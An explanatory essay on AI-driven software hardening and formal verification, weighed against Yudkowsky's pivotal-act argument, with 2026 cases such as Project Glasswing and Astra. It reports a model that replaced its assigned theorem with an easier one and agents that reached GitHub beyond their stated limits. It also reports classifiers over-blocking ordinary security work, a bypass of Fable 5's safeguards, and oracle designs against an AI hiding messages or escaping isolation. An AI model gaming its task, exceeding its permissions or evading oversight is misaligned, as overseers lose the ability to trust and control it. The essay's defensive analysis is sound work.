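# AI-driven hardening and formal verification of critical software as a bounded task for reducing risk

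## What software hardening is and what limited AI is asked to do

Software hardening means changing a program or its configuration so that fewer attacks on it succeed. Engineers have done this by hand for decades by correcting mistakes in code, switching off unused features, and isolating programs so that a break-in to one does not give access to the others. AI systems can now do much of the work of correcting code. Several researchers, companies and public funders therefore want to use them on critical software, meaning the operating systems, browsers and cryptographic libraries that almost all other software depends on, and the programs that run power grids, hospitals and payment systems.

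Ordinary computer crime would be enough to justify hardening software, but AI adds another reason. An AI system that is misused, careless, or misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend) could do much of its damage through computers, using software flaws to get into machines it has no permission to use. If present systems remove those flaws, later and more capable systems will have less to exploit. People disagree about how much that is worth. One line of alignment theory holds that any task safe enough to delegate to an AI is too weak to matter, and that only a "pivotal act" would do, meaning an action that removes for a long time the danger that someone's misaligned AI destroys the world. Hardening is a fair test of that claim because people can describe the job precisely and AI systems already do some of it.

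### Flaws and repairs

Suppose a clinic has a web page where patients type their name to book an appointment. The programmer reserved memory for 64 characters but forgot to reject longer names. That omission is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an attacker make software do what its owner does not allow. Most patients never notice it, but someone who types several thousand carefully chosen characters overwrites the neighbouring memory, which may include the computer's record of which instruction to run next. Those characters are an exploit, an input or program that uses a vulnerability.

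A flaw can sit in code for a long time before anyone finds it, let alone writes an exploit for it. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, announced a defensive programme in *Project Glasswing* (2026). The announcement describes a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

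The clinic's mistake is a buffer overflow, the best-known kind of memory-safety flaw. Memory-safety flaws are those in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an essay on the practical barriers to proving software correct, puts them at 70% of all security vulnerabilities.

A patch is a change to code that removes a vulnerability. Here it is the missing line, which rejects any name longer than 64 characters. A patch protects only the machines it is installed on, so another clinic with the same booking program stays open to attack until its own administrator installs the update. Publishing the flaw too early would endanger that clinic. Researchers therefore practise coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the software's maintainers privately, wait for a fix, and then publish. For flaws that still lacked a fix in April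 2026, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the details that does not reveal them but lets the company show later what it knew and when.

Long before language models could read code, engineers found such flaws automatically by fuzzing, which means feeding a program masses of semi-random input and watching for a crash. A fuzzer pointed at the clinic's form would submit millions of garbled names, some empty, some enormous, and would probably hit the overflow within seconds. Fuzzing does much worse when a flaw needs an unlikely combination of values, because the fuzzer can run the faulty line many times without ever trying that combination. By Anthropic's account, FFmpeg, which many other programs use to encode and decode video, contained a vulnerability for 16 years in a line that automated testing tools had run five million times.

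### Specifications and proofs

Even if a million names cause no harm, the next one might. Covering every possible name requires a proof about the program, and the proof requires a specification, which is an exact statement of what the program must or must not do. For the booking form, the specification might be that the program writes nothing outside its 64 places, whatever the visitor types. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) give a broader example, that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials, and they call it quite easy to write formally. That may be optimistic, because a specification worded this way would still allow access with a stolen password.

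A formal proof derives the specification from the definitions in steps, each justified by a stated rule. *Vitalik* (Buterin, 2026), a translated essay by the co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, illustrates this with the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, ...), in which each number is the sum of the two before it. The claim is that every third number is even and the others are odd. The first three numbers are odd, odd, even. After any block of three with that pattern, the next number is odd plus even, which is odd; the one after is even plus odd, which is also odd; and the third is odd plus odd, which is even. The next block therefore has the same pattern, so checking the first block and this step proves the claim for the whole infinite sequence.

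The same kind of argument works for the booking form if the program stores the name one character at a time. The count of stored characters starts at zero, and the program adds a character only while the count is below 64; otherwise it rejects the character. So the count can never pass 64, however long the name is. Formal verification means proving in this way that a program meets its specification, in a form that a computer can check.

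A small program called a proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, no matter who wrote it. Checking a proof is easier than writing one, just as filling in a sudoku grid may take an hour but confirming that it is right takes a minute. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker for the proof language MetaMath that is only 300 lines of Python. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it therefore does little harm if a language model makes up nonsense when writing a proof, because the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

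Until recently, proving software correct was too expensive for almost everyone. The standard example is seL4, a microkernel (the innermost part of an operating system, kept as small as possible). It had 8,700 lines of code in 2009, and Kleppmann says that proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is about half a working day of a rare specialist's time per line of code. Most software owners would rather accept the bugs. The case for using AI here rests largely on the hope that it will reduce this labor, since finding the proof is the laborious part and a checker can verify any proof the AI finds.

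### Three forms of the proposal

In *find-and-patch* work, an AI looks for vulnerabilities in existing code and helps to repair them before an attacker finds them. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to do this with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. It gave access, with up to $100 million in usage credits, to large software companies, the Linux Foundation and about 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

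People who agree that this work is worth doing disagree about where it leads. Ammann (2026), in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, describes a cat-and-mouse game in which better bug-finding models help attackers and defenders about equally, but only defenders have to get fixes into old systems that cannot easily be shut down. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* adds the old complaint that a defender needs to find every bug while an attacker needs only one good one. Galois has a commercial interest in formal verification, but the complaint is fair. Buterin, however, cites engineers at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, who hold that a program has a finite number of defects and that defenders can at last find them all. The two sides disagree about whether the number of flaws in a large program will fall over time, or whether new code will add flaws as fast as AI removes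 them.

*Rewriting code in a memory-safe language prevents a class of flaw.* In older languages such as C, a programmer's mistake can make a program write to the wrong part of memory. A memory-safe language does not allow this. If the clinic's programmer had used one, the over-long name would have produced an error message or stopped the program, without damaging the neighbouring memory. Rewriting removes both known and undiscovered flaws of this class, while patching removes only known ones. It does not fix mistakes of logic, so a memory-safe booking page can still show one patient another patient's records.

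This form has the fewest advocates. Buterin lists memory-safe languages among the techniques that have reduced vulnerabilities over several decades, and he sees AI-assisted proof as speeding up that trend. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* suggests that AI could translate legacy code into languages with better verification tools. It also warns that cautious organisations may refuse to move a whole codebase, and that it is hard to verify that the translation is correct.

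Most of the advocacy is for using AI to prove code correct, though the proposals vary in ambition. Tegmark and Omohundro go furthest. They want AI to write software that carries its own proof, and eventually hardware that runs nothing else, and they treat secure computers as an earlier, easier step. Safeguarded AI, a programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), was once similarly ambitious and hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through verified "gatekeepers". Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, explains that timely international consensus on this had become less likely. Within about two years, the programme had moved from constraining AI to making society more resilient to it, with cybersecurity first.

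Ammann's letter on patching and proving invited teams to bid for £20 million to verify critical components with AI in eight-week sprints. An independent red team (hired attackers) would test the results of each sprint. Buterin expects software to divide into a small secure core, which people verify with great care, and many less reliable programs around it. The core would include an operating system's kernel. The programs outside it would run with minimal permissions, so a failure in one would do limited harm.

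This kind of work has moved beyond demonstrations. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the guarantees are limited to 239 entry points that fuzzers already used, with inputs under 64 megabytes and a modelled computing environment.

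A single project can also combine a rewrite with a proof. Ammann's letter describes how a team at the Lean FRO, which develops the proof language Lean, used general-purpose AI to rewrite the compression library zlib in Lean and then prove that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original.

### Bounded tasks

This work looks safe to delegate because much of it consists of bounded tasks. A bounded task has a fixed goal, fixed inputs and outputs, limited access, and results that people can check before anyone uses them.

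Writing a proof fits the definition best. The AI receives a program and a specification and returns a file, which the checker accepts or rejects. Buterin advises leaving the model to run unsupervised for hours, then reading only the statement it has proved. He reports that Leanstral, a small model trained to write Lean, once replaced the statement he had given it with one that was easier to prove. The checker accepts any valid proof, even of the wrong statement, so the people in charge have to read the statement to enforce the fixed goal.

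The results of other hardening tasks can be harder to check. An AI that reports a vulnerability can supply an exploit, which engineers can run on an isolated copy of the program to see whether it works. If the AI reports no vulnerabilities, engineers have nothing to run and learn little. A patch is harder to judge than an exploit because it has to fix the vulnerability without breaking anything else or introducing a new one. Unless somebody has written a specification, the maintainers must rely on tests and their own reading of the code.

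### Capability, agency and authority

"Limited AI" is an ambiguous phrase, and this ambiguity causes much of the confusion about hardening. An AI can be limited in capability, agency or authority. Capability is what a system is able to do, agency is the extent to which it chooses and pursues its own steps in an open environment, and authority is what it may do without asking anyone further. A locksmith who can open any door in town has capability. She exercises agency if she chooses which doors to try and decides what to do once inside, and she has authority if a judge has given her a warrant to open a particular house. These properties can easily vary separately. A locksmith who stays at her bench and opens the locks that customers bring her has all of the skill but very little of the agency, and a bailiff with a warrant may be unable to pick a lock.

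Because the AI systems in these proposals are not limited in capability, any limits have to apply to their agency and authority. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that models could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and a model that can find flaws to repair can also find them to attack.

It is not entirely clear how much agency the work requires. Ammann describes the bug-finding method as a short script in which the model went through the code file by file, looked for a flaw it could exploit and tested the exploit, with occasional direction from an expert. Anthropic says Mythos Preview found nearly all of the flaws without human steering. A model that works like this chooses many of its own steps, even if someone else chose the files. The ARIA thesis assumes that AI agents can speed up verification without anyone trusting them blindly, but it acknowledges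 that how much they can contribute still depends on how aligned and reliable they are.

People's authority over the software is limited too. An AI can write a patch without having permission to add it to the program. The maintainer who adds it can't make the thousands of organisations that run the program install the update, and a water plant that doesn't install it remains vulnerable. Ammann notes that there is already a backlog of known patches that haven't been installed.

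The case for hardening by limited AI therefore depends on whether an AI can find and repair flaws in critical software, and prove things about that software, without the sort of agency that would make the AI itself dangerous. It also depends on whether this work makes later systems less dangerous if nobody, human or machine, has broad authority to install the results.

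## The argument that a safely delegated task is too weak to matter

The best-known advocate of the view that hardening cannot matter much is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to keep very capable AI from doing harm. His argument covers every plan to give a limited AI a limited job, whether or not the job involves software. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can reason about the hard sciences at least as well as people do. The argument has four premises:

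1. Soon after one developer can build an AI that endangers the world, others can too.
2. Only a pivotal act will stop them.
3. Any act that strong requires general and dangerous cognition.
4. People cannot, at first, delegate such cognition safely.

### The reasons behind the premises

Yudkowsky expects dangerous AI to spread because the chips that run it are widespread and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. In a 2021 debate with the alignment researcher Richard Ngo, published as a transcript, he said that, at best, there would be a period of three months to two years when only a few developers had AGI. If the careful developers all refrain from building a dangerous system, they only delay the point at which a careless one builds it. Hacking ability has already spread in roughly this way. *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026), on the security expert Bruce Schneier's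 website, describes Anthropic, OpenAI and open-source models as all getting very good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. This gives the premise some support, though a model that can break into a browser is still far from being able to endanger the world.

People who use the term "pivotal act" deliberately keep it narrow, so an action can reduce the danger without counting as one. They picture someone dealing from a deck in which the aces are superintelligences, red if the outcome is good and black if it is ruinous. They would call a card pivotal if it changed the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red, but not if it only raised the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 51%, though such a card would still be well worth having.

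Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is using self-replicating nanomachines to melt every GPU, the type of processor used to train and run AI models. He uses the example to indicate how much power a pivotal act would take, not as a proposal. He says it would be easier to align an AI to carry out the act he actually has in mind, though that act is also politically unthinkable.

He expects danger because he thinks related abilities come together. He argues that nobody can build a system that drives red cars very well but can't drive blue ones. Engineers might train it to refuse blue cars, but it would still have the ability to drive them. Similarly, an AI that could work out how to shut down every rival AI project would understand enough to do terrible things to everyone else.

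Engineers usually make a dangerous technology safe by watching it fail and correcting it. They can't do that if the first serious failure kills everyone, and good behaviour in weak systems may not carry over to strong ones. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, by Yudkowsky's colleague Rob Bensinger, separates two difficulties. One is keeping such a capable system from seeking power as a means to whatever else it is doing. The other is getting it to want the task its operators intended. Yudkowsky thinks people could solve these problems with a century of work and unlimited retries, but that they will have neither.

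If all four premises hold, people can't safely delegate a pivotal act to the first dangerous systems, and nothing less is enough. When Ngo suggested making an AI less agentic or shortening its attention span, Yudkowsky replied that if a rock could save the world, "I can build you a very safe rock." He also asked what anyone would do with an AI limited in those ways.

### Hardening as a pivotal weak act

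A single good counterexample would break the argument. Yudkowsky calls it a "pivotal weak act", and in his essay *AGI Ruin* (2022) he says that no such thing exists. The AI researcher Andrew Critch quotes the passage in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022). It sets three conditions:

- The AI must be passively safe, meaning that its weakness alone keeps it from doing great harm, whatever it is trying to do.
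- The act must be powerful enough to prevent any other AGI from destroying the world a year later.
- The act must be something that people can't already do without AI, since otherwise they could go and do it now.

Whether hardening is passively safe depends on which part of the work the AI does. An AI that only writes proofs for a checker comes close to being passively safe, but one that searches for vulnerabilities does not. The comparison with red and blue cars is almost literally true here, because finding a flaw to repair takes the same skill as finding one to exploit. In *Claude Mythos #2*, Zvi Mowshowitz gives this as the reason Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public and gave it to selected partners. Such a model is safe only while people restrict and watch it. Yudkowsky would compare it to a nuclear core, which is safe only while its operators maintain the features that prevent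 a meltdown.

Hardening comes closer to meeting the condition that people can't already do the task, but only in the sense that they can't do it at the scale needed. Specialists proved the seL4 kernel correct without AI, but the work was too slow to extend to most critical software. Mozilla used Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, although its own engineers had been free to look for them for years. Some of Yudkowsky's defenders argue that an AI too weak to be dangerous can't do anything that a committed group of people couldn't do without it. A large enough group might have found all 271 vulnerabilities, but they were still there, and an AI that makes such work much less laborious can change what actually gets done.

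Hardening fails the condition about stopping other systems. Secure software doesn't prevent anyone from building an AGI, and an AGI could do harm without exploiting any software flaw. In one of Yudkowsky's scenarios, an AI emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, then bribes or persuades someone to mix the products. Every message could pass through perfectly secure computers. Hardening would help against another danger he lists, in which an AI hacks into other people's machines and uses them to build something smarter than itself.

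*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?*, a reply to *AGI Ruin*, reaches much the same conclusion from a more hopeful starting point. It classes designing software to a specification and finding vulnerabilities as "pretty clearly possible, but probably not pivotal". It adds that if the public learned an AI could do these things, investors would probably put more money into making AI more capable.

### The provability oracle

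In a fictional dialogue, Alice and Bob explore how far one can restrict an AI before it stops being useful. Alice begins with an AI that only answers questions. Bob replies that it is only as safe as its goals and much less useful than an AI that can act. Alice then proposes sealing it in a chamber on the Moon with one radio link to Earth. Bob worries that it might manipulate the radio waves or the person reading the answers. Alice limits the answers to a few bits, controls their timing, and suggests asking which of two policies is better for getting the world out of danger. Bob objects that a hostile AI could use even that choice to steer the future.

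Alice's last design is a Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle. Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory is a standard list of axioms from which mathematicians can derive almost all of mathematics. People choose a theorem in advance, and the AI tries to prove it from the axioms. A verifier outputs 1 if the proof is correct and 0 otherwise, and then thermite destroys the verifier. Nobody reads the proof, because a theorem can have many valid proofs and the AI could use its choice among them to send readers a message.

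Bob agrees that this might work but says it is useless. Alice suggests asking whether the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers, is provable. Bob asks how that would save the world. When she answers that the oracle would advance mathematics, he complains that she is "contributing one more thingy to a big pool", which he says people do when they want to present the work they enjoy as decisive.

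Alice insists that the advance could be more than people could manage in two hundred years. Bob says that it would still do little for his own field, the mathematics of AI alignment, because researchers there rarely know which theorem they want and spend most of their effort thinking up theorems. He guesses that the oracle would put them a week or a month ahead. Alice offers to let the AI suggest theorems too. Bob replies that this would give it a rich channel for influencing the design of future AI, and that it might slip something deadly into a framework that looks helpful.

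### When people already know the theorem

Bob calls the oracle useless because people seldom know what to ask it and because the answers would not change the world's situation anyway. Software is a good counterexample to the first claim. Engineers don't need a new theory to know they want a proof that a program never crashes or never writes outside its own memory. The same few statements are worth proving about thousands of programs, so an AI that can only prove what people ask it to prove would have plenty of useful work.

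Verifying an existing program fits Alice's device almost exactly. Engineers supply the program and the statement that it never crashes. If the verifier outputs 1, they know the statement is true, even if they never see the proof. They learn much less from a 0, because the program may be faulty, or the AI may have failed to find a proof or withheld one it found.

Repairing a program takes more than one bit, because the AI has to return new code. Many versions of the code could meet the same specification, and a hostile AI could pick the one that suited it. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* proposes to remove the choice by asking for the shortest correct answer and, if several are equally short, the one that comes first in alphabetical order. People would then extract that answer with yes-or-no questions:

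- They first find its length by asking whether a correct answer shorter than some number of bits exists, and narrowing the range each time.
- They then ask whether a correct answer of that length begins with 0. If so, they ask whether one begins with 00, and if not, whether one begins with 10, and so on to the end.

At one question per bit, a one-kilobyte repair would take about 8,000 questions. The AI can back up a "yes" by showing the verifier an example, but a "no" is harder to check because it means that no example exists. To check a "no", the proposal relies on interactive proofs, in which a verifier with modest computing power sends random challenges to a much stronger prover until the chance of accepting a false claim is tiny. Complexity theorists have shown that such a verifier can check the answer to any problem a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long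 the computation took.

This removes the AI's freedom to choose among correct answers, but it requires a very thorough specification. The shortest program that never crashes does nothing, so to get a useful browser, somebody would have to state everything a browser should do. Stating the right theorem can be as hard for software as Bob finds it in his own field. The AI also keeps some influence, because it could lead people towards certain questions by declining to answer others. The proposal describes this as a potentially fatal obstacle.

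Yudkowsky himself makes an exception for proofs. He told Ngo that a non-agentic superhuman theorem-prover might be much easier to build than other superhuman systems, and that if a machine-readable proof could save the world, he "would pivot there". He expected theorem-proving skill to be slower than most other skills to turn into an ability to take over the world. He worried more about science, because a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and plan experiments to tell them apart.

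On that scale, proving things about code is close to pure mathematics. Finding a vulnerability is a little more like science, because the AI guesses how a program will behave and then tests the guess, though it can do so on an isolated copy. So for hardening by proof, Yudkowsky's case depends much less on the AI being dangerous than on the claim that the results wouldn't be enough.

*Pivotal acts from Math AIs* tries to show how an AI that outputs only formal proofs could do enough to matter. The plan is to use the AI to earn $100 billion or more, spend the money on an international organisation that watches for dangerous AGI research, and win support for bans that friendly governments would enforce. Although the AI would be limited, the people using it would need enormous authority. The plan also conflicts directly with hardening, because the organisation could see less if other people secured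 their software better. The AI's first job for the organisation would be to attack widely used forms of cryptography, and it might go on to produce exploits for unknown flaws.

### Many contributions or a single act

Several critics reject the premise that only a pivotal act would be enough. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied to Yudkowsky in 2022 that many contributions could together reduce risk a great deal without any one of them being decisive. Aligned AI could speed up alignment research, demonstrate the dangers convincingly, and use up opportunities that a misaligned system would otherwise exploit to grow. Hardening fits this picture well because a later system can't use flaws that defenders have already removed.

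Others have made the same point about complicated systems in general. Engineers make a nuclear power station safe by adding many layers of protection, so that a failure in one place doesn't spread, rather than through one heroic intervention. In the comments on Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, a critic complained that the definition of a pivotal act leaves no room to ask which class of small shifts would together change the overall outcome. A defender of pivotal acts replied that a good outcome is more like a lock that only a very specific key can open, in which case many small improvements may still not achieve it.

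Bob's complaint about the big pool is another reply to Christiano. If indirect contributions count, almost anything does, and researchers will be tempted to choose work they know they can finish and then argue that it is relevant. They might describe a paper on truck drivers who lose their jobs to AI as safety research, on the grounds that unemployment harms international relations and bad relations make an arms race more likely. This is a sensible warning about how people set priorities, but it doesn't show that the contributions in the pool can never add up to much. The argument for hardening also has far fewer steps than the argument for the truck driver paper.

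Whether contributions to security add up depends on whether an attacker needs only one flaw or has to get through several barriers. Suppose a machine has 100 flaws, any one of which would let an attacker in, and defenders have a 99% chance of removing each. The chance that they remove all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so an attacker still has a way in about 63% of the time. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* calls this the "many-to-one" problem and says that it has often given attackers the advantage. Layers help the defender. If an attacker has to get through four independent barriers and has an even chance at each, the attack succeeds only one time in sixteen. But the barriers have to be independent, and a later system might be so much better at hacking that whatever gets it through one barrier gets it through all of them.

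### Critch on who should act

Critch also denies that a pivotal act is necessary, but he objects to a single actor carrying one out. He thinks Yudkowsky is right about pivotal weak acts, and for that reason he doesn't want any one laboratory to attempt a pivotal act. *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) argues that even planning one does harm. A company that means to shut down its rivals by force has to hire people who will tolerate that. Its staff will find it hard to trust outsiders, and eventually each other. Its rivals will learn of the plan, fear for their property and even their safety, and race harder. If the company does get a powerful AI, it will feel pressure to use it before anyone can stop it.

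Critch says he has heard dozens of people argue that the first developer of AGI should destroy other developers' hardware, because unsafe AGI could kill everyone and somebody will build it if the first developer allows it. He accepts both reasons but rejects the conclusion, arguing that a company that develops surprising capabilities can show them to influential outsiders who had not believed in them, and that those outsiders can help bring in regulation. One commenter replied that "Humanity should do X" is "not a plan", and that people who favour pivotal acts have already thought of this and doubt that global institutions will listen.

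In his second post, Critch proposes aiming for a "pivotal outcome" that many institutions bring about piece by piece. His example is an "AI immune system" in which the whole internet is far more secure and a network of devices is ready to use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. Different companies and governments could build different parts, so nobody would have to impose the whole system on the rest of the world.

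Yudkowsky replied by asking what "way more secure" meant, and whether Critch was imagining that AGIs with superhuman security skills had rewritten everything to be formally unhackable, even against attacks that make hardware malfunction. He also asked who would run the pulse devices, and what would happen to countries that refused to let anyone monitor their computers. His point was that a plan can sound less frightening than melting GPUs just because its author has left out the frightening parts.

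The criticism is much stronger against the pulse devices than against the secure software. Another commenter pointed out that engineers can already build effectively unhackable systems without superhuman help, if they use specialised hardware, code that nobody can modify and very few inputs. That approach works for a satellite controller. It would be much harder to apply to a program that had to recognise rogue AIs across the internet, because it would need complicated inputs and constant updates.

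Hardening supplies one of Critch's two parts, the one that doesn't require anybody to attack other people's property. But the pulse devices are the part that would stop a rogue AI, and Critch leaves open whether both parts together would be enough. Without the devices, his plan would make the internet much safer, but anyone could still build a dangerous system.

### Defence against out-of-control AI

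In October 2022, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes took up the problem of defending the world against out-of-control AGIs. Max Ra, commenting on an earlier essay by Byrnes, quotes a passage in which Byrnes explains why aligned AGIs might not be able to protect people from misaligned ones. An out-of-control AGI can steal resources, lie, and cause blackouts, wars and pandemics, and it doesn't have to get many people to agree before it acts.

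That passage doesn't contradict any of Yudkowsky's premises. If anything, it supports the claim that ordinary defences won't be enough, which counts against Christiano's more hopeful picture. Hardening would reduce some of the advantages that Byrnes lists, since thieves and saboteurs often rely on vulnerable software, but it would do little about lies or pandemics. The defenders' need to agree with one another also affects hardening directly, because each organisation decides for itself whether to install a patch.

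### A period in which AI is useful but not yet too dangerous

Ngo disputes the premise that very useful work requires dangerous cognition. He argued in 2021 that people might build AIs that understood the world better than humans do but were much less inclined to act in it. Humans evolved where they constantly had to compete and survive, he said, and an AI trained to answer questions might never acquire the same drives. Yudkowsky replied that people who don't know what proving theorems and manipulating humans have in common will overestimate how easy it is to build an AI that can do the first but not the second.

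*AI for AI safety*, a 2025 essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, makes a related case about timing. Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" when AIs are capable enough to help greatly with safety but not yet capable enough to overpower humanity. He wants developers to use that period to make safety work keep pace with AI progress, and to hold back progress where safety work can't keep up. If the sweet spot exists, people can delegate a lot of valuable work before they need to trust an AI that could destroy them. Sceptics doubt that any AI clever enough to be useful will also be limited enough to contain.

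For hardening, the evidence from 2026 favours Ngo and Carlsmith. Mythos found flaws that people had missed for decades, and its partners used it for repairs without losing control of the world. This shows that some useful work comes before the most dangerous capabilities, though it doesn't refute Yudkowsky, whose premise concerns acts far more powerful than repairing a browser. The length of the period between the two therefore matters. In 2021 Yudkowsky expected less than five years to pass between roughly human-level AGI and systems that could destroy the world if someone scaled them up. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos as an attempt to give defenders an edge before the same abilities become common, which could happen in far less than five years.

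## Deciding what the AI may know, touch and do

However long that period lasts, anyone who wants to use it for hardening must first decide which files the AI may read, which machines it may reach, and what it may change without asking. The answers depend on the job, and hardening involves at least five different jobs.

### Five roles

The table lists the five roles in rising order of access.

| Role | Access it needs | What it produces | Who checks the result | Worst plausible failure |
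|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof writer | A copy of the program and the statement to prove | A proof | A proof checker, and a person who reads the statement | People rely on a valid proof of the wrong statement |
| Code reader | A copy of the source code and design documents | Reports of suspected vulnerabilities | A second AI that sees only the report and the code, then security engineers | Reports of unrepaired flaws reach an attacker |
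| Tester | A running copy of the program on an isolated machine, and tools for building exploits | Working exploits | Engineers, who run each exploit again on a fresh copy | The AI gets out of the isolated machine and attacks real systems |
| Patch author | A copy of the code and its tests, and a way to propose changes | A patch | The tests and the program's maintainers | Maintainers accept a patch with a new vulnerability in it and send it to every user |
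| Operator | Passwords or keys for systems in use | Installed updates and changed settings | A person who approves each change, or a monitor that can stop it | A hospital or power company loses data, service or control of its systems |

The order is based on access, not difficulty. Proving something about a kernel takes far more skill than installing an update, but a bad update can shut down a hospital ward's computers, while the kernel is unchanged by a bad proof. The tester is hard to place because it has no authority over anything outside its own machine, yet its failure could do more harm than the patch author's, since its job is breaking into things.

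Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code* (2026) gives advice on the middle rows. An AI that only reads code can work in a container, a light form of isolation. Exploits should run in a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) that can't reach the owner's real systems. Engineers connect the virtual machine to the network to install what it needs, save a snapshot, and then cut the connection. Each run starts from the snapshot and can contact only the service that runs the AI model. The AI should never have access to passwords or keys.

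An AI that reads code works better with design documents, a history of past vulnerabilities, and a description of whom the system trusts. Without that description, it may report as a flaw an action that only a trusted administrator could take. These documents would also be very useful to an attacker, so they need protecting. Anthropic also recommends withholding the first AI's reasoning from the second AI that checks its reports, because the second may simply agree with it.

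An organisation can sometimes do without a tester. Several teams, including Anthropic's, found that current models are good at finding vulnerabilities just by reading source code. Skipping the tester means more work afterwards, because nobody has a working exploit to show that a suspected flaw is real.

Telling an AI about a limit doesn't enforce it. One team Anthropic worked with told a model it had no network access, but the model found it could download files from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. On another team, an AI replied to somebody's problem report on GitHub during a scan. Neither did any damage, but both did things their operators had not planned for and could have blocked.

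Security specialists think this kind of control deserves much more work. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank areas of AI security by importance. Permission frameworks for AI agents came third. Formal verification of security properties came ninth, and in this ranking it meant proving that an AI can't take certain dangerous actions, such as copying data out of a system. Some of the authors disclose that they work for companies that sell testing or oversight of AI agents, so they have an interest in the results.

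### Why "limited" now means limited permissions

The general models people use for hardening can write proofs, but they can also find and exploit vulnerabilities, and a developer can't easily remove that ability without making them worse at writing proofs. These models therefore aren't "limited" in the sense older discussions usually meant, which was that an AI couldn't do very much.

To repair a flaw in the clinic's booking form, an AI has to find it, which is also an attacker's first step. Turning the flaw into an exploit takes more skill, but defenders want that skill too, because a working exploit can show that a flaw matters. Even announcing a flaw can help an attacker. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already public vulnerability in the Windows kernel. An attacker working at that speed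 would have left users very little time to install the patch.

The words of a request often don't reveal its purpose either. "Find the security flaws in this code" could come from the code's owner or from a thief. Anthropic uses classifiers, separate AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) puts finding vulnerabilities among the ambiguous requests, which the classifiers block along with the clearly harmful ones. The public therefore can't use the AI for some of the ordinary work of reading code.

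Developers can restrict who may use a model and what the model may reach during use. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) distinguishes the two dangers that call for these restrictions. A malicious person might use the model for an attack, or the model might take harmful actions nobody authorised. Vetting customers helps only with the first danger, since an honest customer can still have a badly isolated machine.

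### Restrictions on who may use the models

Anthropic was restricting users when it withheld its Mythos-class models in the spring of 2026. In May, it said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to keep such models from being misused to cause severe harm. It also expected many other companies to develop similar models soon.

On 9 June Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone, with classifiers that passed most cybersecurity requests to an older, weaker model. Claude Mythos 5, with the cyber safeguards lifted, went to the partners in Project Glasswing, which by then had grown to roughly 200 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. Anthropic said the safeguards affected fewer than 5% of Fable sessions on average. That average covers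 all users, and people doing security work presumably encountered them far more often.

Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls on both models. It had learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, including the defenders. It then found that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

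The government had little evidence in advance about how much the bypass mattered, so its caution was understandable. But blocking a skill that weaker models already have does little to stop attackers, and it hinders people repairing their own code. The episode also showed that defenders who rely on a few tightly held models to harden software can lose access to them overnight.

OpenAI faced the same choice in August. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a "Critical" rating for Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model earns that rating if it can do either of two things without a person guiding it:

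- find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working exploits for them;
- devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra qualified. In expert-led tests, Astra got through the defences of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control.

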